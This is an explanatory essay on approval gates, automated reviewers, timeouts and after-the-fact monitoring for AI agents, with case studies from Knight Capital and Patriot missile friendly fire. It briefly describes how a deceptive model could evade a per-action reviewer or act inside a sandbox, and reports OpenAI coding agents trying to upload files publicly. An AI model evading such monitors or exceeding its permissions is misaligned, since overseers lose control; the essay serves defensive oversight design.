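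Users can also reverse a refusal later. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions that the user can approve for another try, and Codex offers a similar list, although the retry goes through the reviewer again. This is close to parking the action, but a full version would also save the paused run so the agent could resume at the same point the next day.

A shared reviewer creates a new dependence, because if the service behind the classifier fails, every agent that relies on it loses permission for the same kinds of action at once. Agents can still read files and edit the project. Claude Code may also stop a turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict, which prevents an agent from spending hours on attempts that can't succeed.

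### What is lost when a person no longer decides

A classifier has to infer from a transcript what the user meant, which the user already knows. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In an example from its documentation, a user tells the agent not to publish anything before a review, and the classifier enforces this by rereading the conversation. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation to save space and drop the message containing the instruction, which a user would probably remember.

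Different users also make different mistakes, so one may catch a dangerous command that another, tired user approved. A command that gets past the classifier may do so for everyone, and an attacker can practise against the classifier in advance. In the tester study, however, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

Neither reviewer can be the only defence against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. A person answering the same prompt would have much the same difficulty, so the weakness comes as much from judging actions one at a time as from removing the person.

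*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only constant prompts or an automated reviewer, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests ways to keep people attentive, such as flagging careless approvals and moving people between tasks before they tire. These measures might improve the answers, but they would not shorten the wait for an absent user.

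Some of the engineers in Vorwerck's account require human approval only where a mistake would be damaging or hard to undo. One at Nuro returns to manual approval before the agent sends comments on colleagues' code. Another, at the healthcare company Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. With so few requests, they are more likely to read each one. But a rule that forces a prompt also blocks the agent until someone answers, so an overnight run that reaches one at 10:05 will still be waiting in the morning.

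## Pausing an agent without tying up the system: the Model Context Protocol and saved workflows

Sometimes a tool, rather than the agent calling it, needs a person's approval. The tool may run on another company's servers, so a long wait can tie up those servers as well as the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that agents use to call such tools, and developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. Under earlier versions, a tool that needed an answer from the user typically tied up part of its server until the answer came. The version released on 28 July 2026 lets the server finish its response and stop tracking the call before the user answers.

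### Asking over an open connection

In MCP, the client is the program that runs the agent, and the server is the program that offers the tools. A busy server runs as several identical copies, with a load balancer distributing requests among them. Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman (2026), in *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the proposal behind the new version, describe how a tool used to ask the user something partway through a call:

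1. The client calls the tool, and the load balancer sends the call to copy A.
2. A opens a long-lived connection to the client, sends its question over it and keeps the half-finished call in memory.
3. The user answers. The client sends the answer as a separate request, which the load balancer may send to copy B.
4. A has to find out somehow that B has the answer.
5. A finishes the call and returns the result over the connection it kept open.

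Operators had two ways to get the answer to A. They could give all copies a shared database, which is expensive and can itself fail. Or they could make the load balancer send each client back to the same copy, which spreads the load unevenly and loses the paused call if that copy goes down.

Either way, the connection stayed open, and Caldeira (2026) describes the problems this caused in *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents*. Network equipment closes connections that have been quiet for too long, and routine software updates shut down the process that holds the paused call. Each open connection also takes up memory while someone reads the question. If a server receives one such call per second and each takes 2 seconds, about 2 connections are open at any moment. If people take 20 minutes to answer, about 1,200 are open.

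Many operators avoided the problem by not asking. Roth and colleagues report that many remote servers rarely used these questions or blocked them. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase said that its tools could not easily ask users to confirm an action, such as a query that would delete data. The new version makes this possible. The burden of waiting had kept developers from building an approval step, whereas some Claude Code users removed an existing one because waiting was a nuisance.

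### The new exchange, message by message

Caldeira built a demonstration in which an agent wants to run a script called `V004__drop_legacy_users.sql` on a production database. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The client calls the tool `apply_db_migration` and names the database and the script.
2. The server recognises that the script deletes data. It returns a result of type `input_required`, which contains a form for the user and a continuation value called `requestState`. This ends the response, and the server keeps no connection or paused work.
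3. The user fills in the form. The client makes the same call again under a new request number, adding the answers and the unchanged continuation value.
4. Any copy of the server can take this second call. It checks the continuation value, reads the answers and returns a result of type `complete`.

The continuation value contains whatever the server would otherwise have to store. In the demonstration, this is the database, the script name and the time, with a signature that reveals tampering. If a tool requires several answers, the value can also carry the earlier ones. Caldeira ran only one copy of the server and simulated the migration, so the demonstration did not test whether a second copy could take over.

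If the user never answers, the client never repeats the call and the script does not run, so the gate fails closed and requires no further work from the server. The Model Context Protocol specification page *Multi Round-Trip Requests* tells servers not to assume that a client will ever come back.

But the client still has to wait for the user. By default, the official Python kit runs a function to collect the user's answer and then repeats the original call, so the agent may be stuck until that function returns. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests* explains that a developer can avoid this by storing the continuation value and letting another process repeat the call later. The agent then also needs a way to save its own place.

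### Saving the agent's place

A saved workflow writes its progress to durable storage, so the program can stop completely and resume days later. LangGraph, LangChain's toolkit for building agents as a series of steps, has a function called `interrupt` that saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for someone to resume the run with an answer.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, offers a similar function with an optional time limit. According to its *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a workflow can wait for months without keeping an agent running. In the example given, an expense claim, the limit is seven days.

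If an agent keeps running while it waits for a reviewer, the service hosting it may end its session. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a service for running agents that regularly checks whether each one is still responding. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that the wait can prevent an agent from responding to these checks, in which case the service ends the session after 15 minutes.

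### A database migration, with and without the lock

Saving a workflow frees memory, processes and connections, but it does not automatically release what the agent has taken from others. The same is true of saved transactions in the database PostgreSQL. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, and PostgreSQL lets a program set a finished one aside, disconnect and commit it later. A developer asked whether a website could use this for transactions lasting longer than a single page request. In *Re: PREPARE TRANSACTION and webapps*, Lane (2005) replied that the transaction "still holds its locks", so leaving it for a long time was as bad as never setting it aside.

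Suppose an agent has to run a migration (a change to a database's structure) on an online shop's `orders` table. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, many such changes take a lock that blocks even reading the table, and the lock normally lasts until the transaction ends. The agent needs approval from the database administrator, who is in a meeting from 14:00 to 15:30.

| | Agent asks while holding the lock | Agent asks before taking the lock |
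|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | It changes the table inside a transaction, sets the transaction aside and asks for approval to commit. | It reads that the table's structure is at version 41 and asks for approval to run the script on that version. |
| Until 15:30 | Nobody can read or change the table. | The shop works normally. |
| 15:30 | The administrator approves, and the agent commits. | The administrator approves. The agent takes the lock, checks that the version is still 41, makes the change, sets the version to 42 and commits. |
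| Time locked | 90 minutes | About 2 seconds |

In the first run, if the shop sends 20 queries a second to `orders` and has 100 database connections, stuck queries occupy all of them within 5 seconds. Customers then can't even load product pages, which use other tables. This would happen even if the agent's own process had shut down at 14:00. In the second run, about 40 queries wait up to 2 seconds each.

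The second run is a compare-and-swap in which a person gives approval between the read and the write. If a colleague changes the table at 14:40, the version becomes 42, the agent's check fails and the agent has to ask again. As with the payment from the shared account, the check and the change must happen as one step, under the lock. The approval should also include a fingerprint of the script, so that a different script cannot run under the same approval.

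The disadvantage of asking first is that the administrator has to approve the change before seeing its result. To avoid this, the agent can run the script on a copy of the database and show the administrator the result with the request.

### Approvals that go stale

An approval that was right when the reviewer gave it can be wrong by the time the agent uses it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents that read something in one step and act on it later, assuming that nothing has changed.

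Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals expire in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals that were correct when issued would no longer have been acceptable eight simulation steps later. The length of a step differs between the systems, so these results can't be converted into minutes of delay for a human reviewer.

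Their remedy is to give each approval a lifetime equal to the distance to the safety limit divided by the recent average change per step. If the limit on lost data is 10%, the current loss is 6%, and it has been changing by about 1 percentage point a step, the approval lasts four steps. This reduced expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. A sudden jump can still reach the limit sooner than estimated, and the rule also discards some approvals that would have remained valid.

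A version check tests directly whether something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Someone who corrects a comment in the `orders` table's description might move it to version 42 and void the administrator's approval. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several checks on 16 kinds of operation in PostgreSQL, including migrations. They made changes between the agent's read and its write, some harmless and some not:

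| What the system checks just before acting | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Whether anything in the whole system has changed | 100% |
| Whether the record's version has changed | 80% |
| Whether the listed safety conditions still hold | 0% |

None of these checks let an unsafe action through in the main test. In a further test, the third check missed all five dangers that nobody had listed as conditions. When a change fell in the gap between checking the conditions and writing in a separate operation, the results were unsafe in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check at all.

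A false alarm causes more delay with a human reviewer, because the agent has to wait for a second answer, and this favours checking conditions over checking a version number. But an administrator who approves a migration may rely on facts that nobody has written down, and only a version check protects against changes to those. A reasonable compromise is to use a version number that covers as little as possible, such as the structure of one table instead of the whole database.

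The version number should come from the software that read the data, because language models sometimes copy it incorrectly. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model wrote a different version number from the one it was shown. When the wrong number matched the version after a dangerous change, the check passed. Across three models, this let unsafe actions through in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none when the software recorded the number.

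### Repeated effects and reused approvals

Resuming a saved workflow can repeat work. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so if the step opens a support ticket and then asks for approval, it opens a second ticket when the answer arrives. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step, or else to make them idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Cloudflare's tool for pausing code that an agent has written also reruns the code, but takes the results of completed calls from a log.

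Separate steps don't remove the risk entirely, because a program can crash after making a payment but before recording it. The usual guard is to give each operation a unique number so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates. In the migration example, the version check already guards against duplicates, because a second attempt finds version 42 instead of 41 and stops.

A client could also reuse an old approval deliberately. The continuation value passes through the client, so under the MCP specification, servers are to treat it as something an attacker may control. If the value affects what someone is allowed to do, the server must be able to detect tampering. It should also tie the value to one user and one request, and make it expire soon. According to the specification, these measures don't prevent the same user from submitting the same approved request twice before the value expires.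 If an approval must work only once, the server has to record its use where all copies of the server can access the record. The most important actions therefore still need some shared storage.

A short expiry is also a problem when reviewers are slow. Caldeira's continuation values last 5 minutes and the Python kit's default is 10, so the administrator would return from the meeting long after the request had expired. A developer can set a longer expiry, but the table then has more time to change, which makes the version check more important.

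By default, the Python kit also encrypts continuation values with a key that exists only in the process that created it. After a restart, or on another copy of the server, the value cannot be decrypted and the user has to start again. Unless the developer sets a shared key, the pause still depends on one process surviving, which is what the new protocol was meant to avoid.

None of these guards proves that a person answered. The signature shows that the server created the continuation value, but the client supplies the answer and can make one up. The example program in the Python kit supplies a fixed answer without asking anyone. For serious actions, the decision should therefore reach the tool through a channel the agent can't use. AWS recommends that the reviewer use a separate application, which holds the necessary credentials and reports the decision to the workflow.

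### Two agents and two reviewers

An agent that holds something while it asks for approval can also cause a deadlock. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, identified four conditions that must all hold for one to occur:

- **Mutual exclusion:** only one party can use a resource at a time.
- **Hold and wait:** a party keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- **No preemption:** nobody can take a resource away from the party that holds it.
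- **Circular wait:** each party waits for something that the next one holds, and the last waits for the first.

Suppose agent A has locked the `orders` table for its migration, and agent B has reserved the company's only test server to try out a new release of the shop's software. The database administrator won't approve A's migration without a trial run on the test server. The release manager won't approve B's release until it has produced a report from the `orders` table. Neither agent can get approval until the other releases what it holds.

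Both reviewers have answered promptly, so faster reviewers or deputies who followed the same rules would not help. A database can normally detect a deadlock among its own locks and cancel one of the transactions, but it can't detect this one because part of the cycle lies outside the database, in a test server and two people's requirements.

Hold and wait is the easiest condition to remove. As UC Davis' *Four Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Deadlock* explains, deadlock can't occur if a process has to release its resources whenever it requests new ones. For an oversight gate, this means an agent may submit an action for approval only when it holds nothing that others need. Agent A's designer could follow this rule without knowing about B. A would undo its unfinished change and unlock the table before asking for approval. B could then produce its report, get its approval and free the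 test server for A's trial.

The other conditions are harder to remove. Mutual exclusion has to stay because two migrations can't safely change the same table at the same time. Taking a resource away works for a database transaction, which the database can roll back, but not for an agent that has sent half of a set of emails. Agents could prevent circular waits by taking resources in the same fixed order, but all the teams would have to agree on that order, and a reviewer may disrupt it by unexpectedly demanding a trial run.

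Designers also cannot count on the agents to resolve a deadlock themselves. *DPBench* (2026) tested language models on a classic deadlock puzzle and found that, under default conditions, their results were hard to distinguish from chance, and that they often just waited.

*The Multi-Agent Deadlock That Hangs on Two Calendars*, a blog post on tianpan.co, argues that agent systems with approval queues meet all four conditions for deadlock by default. This is overstated, because an agent that parks its action doesn't meet the second condition, holding resources while waiting. But parking doesn't help in the post's invented example, where two agents each need information that only the other can produce and neither will answer first. They have nothing to release, so only a time limit or an attentive person can end the wait.

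### When no answer comes

AWS lists approval steps without a time limit or an escalation path among common mistakes. When the limit expires, its guidance is to notify a second reviewer, go to management, or fall back on something safe, usually blocking the action. The guidance does not include letting the action go ahead. AWS allows agents to act without asking only where someone has decided so in advance. Agents may carry out read-only operations on their own, and a reviewer can give standing approval for a specific command or resource, although the riskiest operations should not qualify or should need regular reconfirmation.

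| Response to silence | Suits the migration if | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The shop can keep using the old table structure. | Useful work never happens, and nobody notices. |
| Escalate to a deputy | The change is needed soon, for example because the database is running out of space. | The deputy approves without understanding the request. |
| Proceed | A reviewer has already approved this kind of change on this table. | Every later change that fits the description goes ahead unseen. |

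Escalating and refusing work well together. The agent pauses the migration. If the overseer doesn't answer within a set time, the system asks a deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer either, it refuses the action. If each person has a 90% chance of answering in time and their absences are unrelated, 1% of requests will go unanswered. The share could be higher on a public holiday, when both may be away.

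AWS advises saving the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences before notifying anyone, so a deputy can work from the same record as the first reviewer. The request should go to the deputy only if the first reviewer doesn't answer. If a refusal also sent it on, an agent could keep asking until someone approved. Once one reviewer has answered, the system should close the request for the other, or it may receive two conflicting decisions.

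How soon to send a reminder or escalate depends on how much harm the wait can do. Cloudflare's example sends a reminder after 4 hours and escalates after 24, which is fine for an expense claim but too slow for a database that will be full by evening. tianpan.co's *The Approval Queue Nobody Drains* recommends giving each queue an owner and monitoring both the number of requests and the age of the oldest. The age matters because two requests that have waited eight hours suggest that the reviewer is away, while forty recent ones may only mean that a batch has just arrived.

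A single line of code can determine what happens when a wait for approval expires. In Cloudflare's example of handling a timeout, the program checks for an approval and stops if there is none. The basic example on the same page leaves out that check. If an expired wait returns an empty answer, as the timeout example implies, the basic version would process the expense claim without approval.

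## Acting first and reviewing later: Knight Capital and the monitoring of coding agents

An expense claim that goes through because a wait expired is the result of a programming mistake, but after-the-fact review lets actions through on purpose, so even a very slow overseer never stalls the work. This also makes a missing overseer harder to notice. A stalled agent draws attention to the absence because somebody wants the work finished, while under after-the-fact review the work looks the same whether or not anyone reads the record.

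The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 while its staff watched the results of its software's trades instead of checking orders before the software sent them. The software, which was not an AI agent, made about 1,500 trades a second without human approval.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, set out what went wrong in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

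1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer had all the shares ordered. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
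4. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders for shares that customers already had.

SMARS made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the orders were complete, but SMARS never received this information.

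From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to find the cause afterwards.

Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. But the monitoring tool sent no alerts and did not display the account's limit, so the person watching had to remember it. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

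Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight's overseers were therefore present and not especially slow by human standards. They could see that something was wrong, but they needed time to find the cause, and no one had decided in advance that they should stop the system before looking for it.

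### Checks before each order

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010. Under it, brokers that send orders directly to exchanges must have controls that stop an order before it leaves if it would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is out of range, or if it appears to be a duplicate.

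These checks are automated blocking gates. An order does not leave until it has passed, but the check only compares a few numbers, so it takes a tiny fraction of a second. A computer can check every order without tiring or being called away. It can still break down, in which case the gate should fail closed.

The SEC found that Knight could have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and SMARS buys them 100 at a time. A gate that keeps a running total of the shares already ordered would refuse the eleventh order. A gate that examined orders one at a time might have passed all of Power Peg's, because each could look normal. Knight had a check on prices, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, and the 212 orders were of this type.

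A limit on the total is cruder, but it can catch errors that nobody has foreseen. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not linked it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If they built up evenly, a working limit would have stopped the orders within the first second.

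The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which suggests that Knight already had a strong financial reason to install such checks. In its reviews, Knight had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

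Machine gates suit trading because share counts and capital limits are easy to express as numbers, but no similar calculation shows whether an agent's email to a customer is misleading. Knight was still at risk after the orders stopped because it held billions of dollars in positions whose value could change by the minute.

### What can be undone

A database can safely run an optimistic transaction before checking it, because a transaction that fails the check has changed nothing that anyone else uses. A coding agent can work in much the same way on a branch, a separate copy of a project's files. It can make a hundred edits without asking, but a reviewer must approve them before they are merged into the shared version.

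Some tasks need each step to take effect before the next one begins. Long database transactions that hold their locks to the end keep other transactions waiting, so Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting them into short transactions that each take effect and release their locks on finishing. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction that undoes its effect as far as possible. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

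Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, and finds that no hire car is available. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, but this does not restore the original situation. The airline may keep a fee, and it may have turned another passenger away while the agent held the seat.

Compensation also tends to become harder with time. If an agent wrongly halves a price at 9:00 and a reviewer corrects it at 9:30, the shop still has to decide what to do about the 40 customers who ordered in between. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but not at the prices it had paid, and the $460 million it lost was in effect the cost of compensation. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

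| Agent's action | Can someone roll it back? | Can someone compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a file on a branch | Yes, by discarding the branch | No need |
| Changes a price in a live shop | Only until a customer sees it | Mostly, by correcting the price and settling with buyers |
| Orders goods | No, once the supplier accepts | Often, by cancelling or returning them |
| Sends money to a fraudster | No | No, once the fraudster has withdrawn it |
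| Publishes customers' medical records | No | No, once people have copied them |
| Deletes the only copy of a file | No | No |

Two actions of the same type can differ in whether they can be undone. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe in *Regulating AI Agents* how Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. It lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A supplier may well take back a crate of drinks, but probably not live fish. A rule that lets an agent place any order under $100 without approval would not account for this difference.

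Designers can often make an action reversible by changing how the agent carries it out. The agent can move files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days instead of deleting them, or hold emails in an outbox for ten minutes before sending them. The email delay is a veto window, so it only helps if someone checks the outbox within those ten minutes.

### Expected harm against the cost of waiting

Whether an agent should act before review depends on how much harm an error does before a reviewer finds it and how much waiting costs. As an invented example, suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer takes 30 minutes and catches every error, and waiting costs $40 an hour in delayed work.

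| | Edit to shared code | Transfer of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the action is wrong | $100 an hour until the review, plus $50 to repair it | $50,000, however soon the review comes |
| Expected harm if the agent acts first | 1% × ($50 + $50) = $1 | 1% × $50,000 = $500 |
| Cost of waiting for approval | $20 | $20 |

The agent should make the edit at once and wait before making the transfer. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the reviewer catches more than 4% of the wrong transfers, since 4% of $500 is $20.

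The case for making the edit before review is stronger when the reviewer is absent. If the reviewer is away for 24 hours, waiting costs $960, while the expected harm from acting first rises only to $24.50.

The transfer is a harder case. After 12.5 hours, waiting has cost $500, as much as the expected loss from sending the money unreviewed, so on these numbers an agent that knew the reviewer would be away for longer should send it immediately. But the 1% error rate comes from a system in which someone checks transfers. If people learned that transfers went through whenever the reviewer was away, those with fraudulent invoices would submit them on those days. With a deputy who could answer within an hour, the delay would cost at most $40 and someone would still check the transfer.

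The calculation also treats each error as separate, which is its main weakness. Knight lost $460 million because the same fault was repeated 4 million times, at an average loss of about $115 per trade. A small chance of losing $115 would not justify holding up a single trade for human approval.

One solution is to limit how much an agent can do between reviews. For example, a customer service agent could issue $50 refunds without approval until $5,000 worth were awaiting review. It would then hold any further refunds until a reviewer had checked some of the earlier ones. However long the reviewer is away, the company can lose at most $5,000 in unreviewed refunds. This makes stalls possible again, which is useful here because customers will complain about missing refunds and someone will notice that the reviews have stopped.

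The limit needs to cover all agents that could share a fault. If 200 agents run the same faulty software and each has its own limit of $5,000, the company could still lose $1 million.

### OpenAI's reviews of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK explained that these agents are a sensitive case because they can reach some of the company's systems, and can inspect the code behind its safeguards and could try to change it. After each session ended, a separate AI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined it, including the agent's reasoning and the tools it used, for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security rules. Within 30 minutes, the model assigned a category and a severity and alerted the relevant teams. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

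The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, far more than people could have read, but it started only after a session had finished. If an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., as the one at Nuro did, a harmful action at 10:05 p.m. could go unexamined for almost seven and a half hours.

This delay is a strong reason to check some actions before they run. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to upload files to the public internet. If such an upload succeeds, a review half an hour later can identify the files but cannot retrieve every copy. Auto-review, which Trębacz and colleagues introduced a month later, checks some actions before they run.

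OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists four automated layers of monitoring that come before any human response. The first is a set of activation probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The next three are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. The stated aim is for people to intervene before an incident escalates.

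Layers like these can save a lot of human attention if each one examines only what the previous one flags. Suppose the first three layers each pass on 5% of what they receive. Out of 100,000 sessions, 5,000 reach the second layer, 250 the third and about 12 the fourth. But an incident missed by one layer never reaches the next. If each of the first three catches 90% of real incidents, and their errors are independent, only 73% reach the fourth. The company also needs to examine some unflagged sessions to find out what the early layers miss. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests of the system.

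Overseers also need a way to stop the problems they detect, and Knight's staff had no procedure for doing so. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $6 million in 35 seconds, compared with the $460 million it lost in 45 minutes.

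But the 35 seconds start only after the decision to intervene. If a monitor took 30 minutes to flag a session and a person took another ten to decide, the stop itself would account for less than 2% of the total delay, so faster detection would help far more than a faster stop.

Control Room is also designed to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. This approach, called failing closed, suits research, where an interrupted job usually loses computing time and has to repeat some work. It would be a poor rule for a fleet of cars in traffic. Even in research, Control Room has the same weakness as a single service that renews permissions, because one fault could stop many healthy jobs at once.

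OpenAI has kept its monitoring alongside these earlier checks, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring as parts of the same approach. This division is sensible because a check before execution has to judge one action quickly, while a later review can examine a whole session and find a pattern in actions that each looked harmless.

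### Three months of reviewing conversations

After-the-fact review still depends on people doing it well for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who, as part of their ordinary jobs, oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

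The students and the assistant had 2,493 interactions. Eight tutors each reading five conversations a week for twelve weeks would cover 480, or about a fifth of the total if each interaction was one conversation and no two tutors chose the same one. The tutors could manage this workload, but they disliked the repetition, which one compared to a chore. Over the term they brought up the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

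The tutors also doubted that their work had any effect. One said that tutors "don't know whether it helps". Their doubt was reasonable. The lecturer wanted to check the feedback's quality before letting it change the assistant, and the researchers used it for only one update, in week 9. A tutor's correction in week 3 did not help a student who had received a bad answer in week 2.

The tutors' judgements contradicted each other, which is the most serious finding for the quality of review. The tutors had no agreed standard for a good answer, for example on how much of a solution the assistant should reveal. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another.

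In week 9, the researchers also changed the tutors' software so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and receive comments on their feedback. Tutors valued the choice and the contact with colleagues, but remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can display a standard or help people discuss one, but someone responsible for the system has to set the standard.

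The study involved eight people and a low-stakes task, and it did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether bored reviewers miss more. It does identify a problem that a limit on unreviewed actions would not solve. If two reviewers would judge the same refund differently, a review by one of them is weak evidence that the refund was right.

A company can measure this by giving several reviewers the same records and comparing their answers. It can also plant known errors among the records, as Anthropic did with permission prompts. If reviewers find only three of ten planted errors, the company should lower the limit on unreviewed work or check more actions before they happen, even if the reviewers have read every record on time.

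## Rules for an operator who does not answer: missiles, drones and the EU AI Act

Reviewing a decision afterwards cannot undo a missile strike on the wrong aircraft. A missile crew may have only a minute to answer, and a drone can lose its radio link to the pilot. Armed forces and aviation authorities therefore decide in advance what these machines do when no answer comes, and they have chosen very different defaults. The European Union's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop certain AI systems, but mostly does not specify what happens if the overseers do not respond.

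### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its radar tracks flying objects, its computer classifies them and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot doesn't fire until an operator authorises it, so this mode is an approval gate that fails closed. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which makes this mode a veto window.

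The logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded, so mistakes are more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step of the interception.

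A system with a veto window can keep up with many targets because it doesn't wait for the operator's approval. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check a radar track and the system fires after 60. If ten tracks appear at once, the operator can check only three. Automatic mode then fires at the other seven as if the operator had approved, while semi-automatic mode fires at none of the seven. Firing may save lives in a real attack, but if some of the seven are friendly aircraft, it kills their crews.

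### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent a radio query to check whether it was a friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

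Two methods of identifying the Tornado had failed. Its identification equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display, so it sent no encrypted reply. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

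An overseer needs a reason to object, and this crew had little information besides the computer's own classification. The computer used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. More time would still have helped, because the Tornado was descending towards its base and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

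According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile, which sounds more like a hurried approval than a missed veto. Hawley nevertheless traces both of Patriot's friendly-fire incidents that year to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The difference between approving a launch and failing to veto one may have been small in practice, since the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An operator who approves whatever the computer recommends gives no more protection than one who stays silent. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

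### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, this arrangement failed as follows:

1. Radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
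3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected target, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, and it homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

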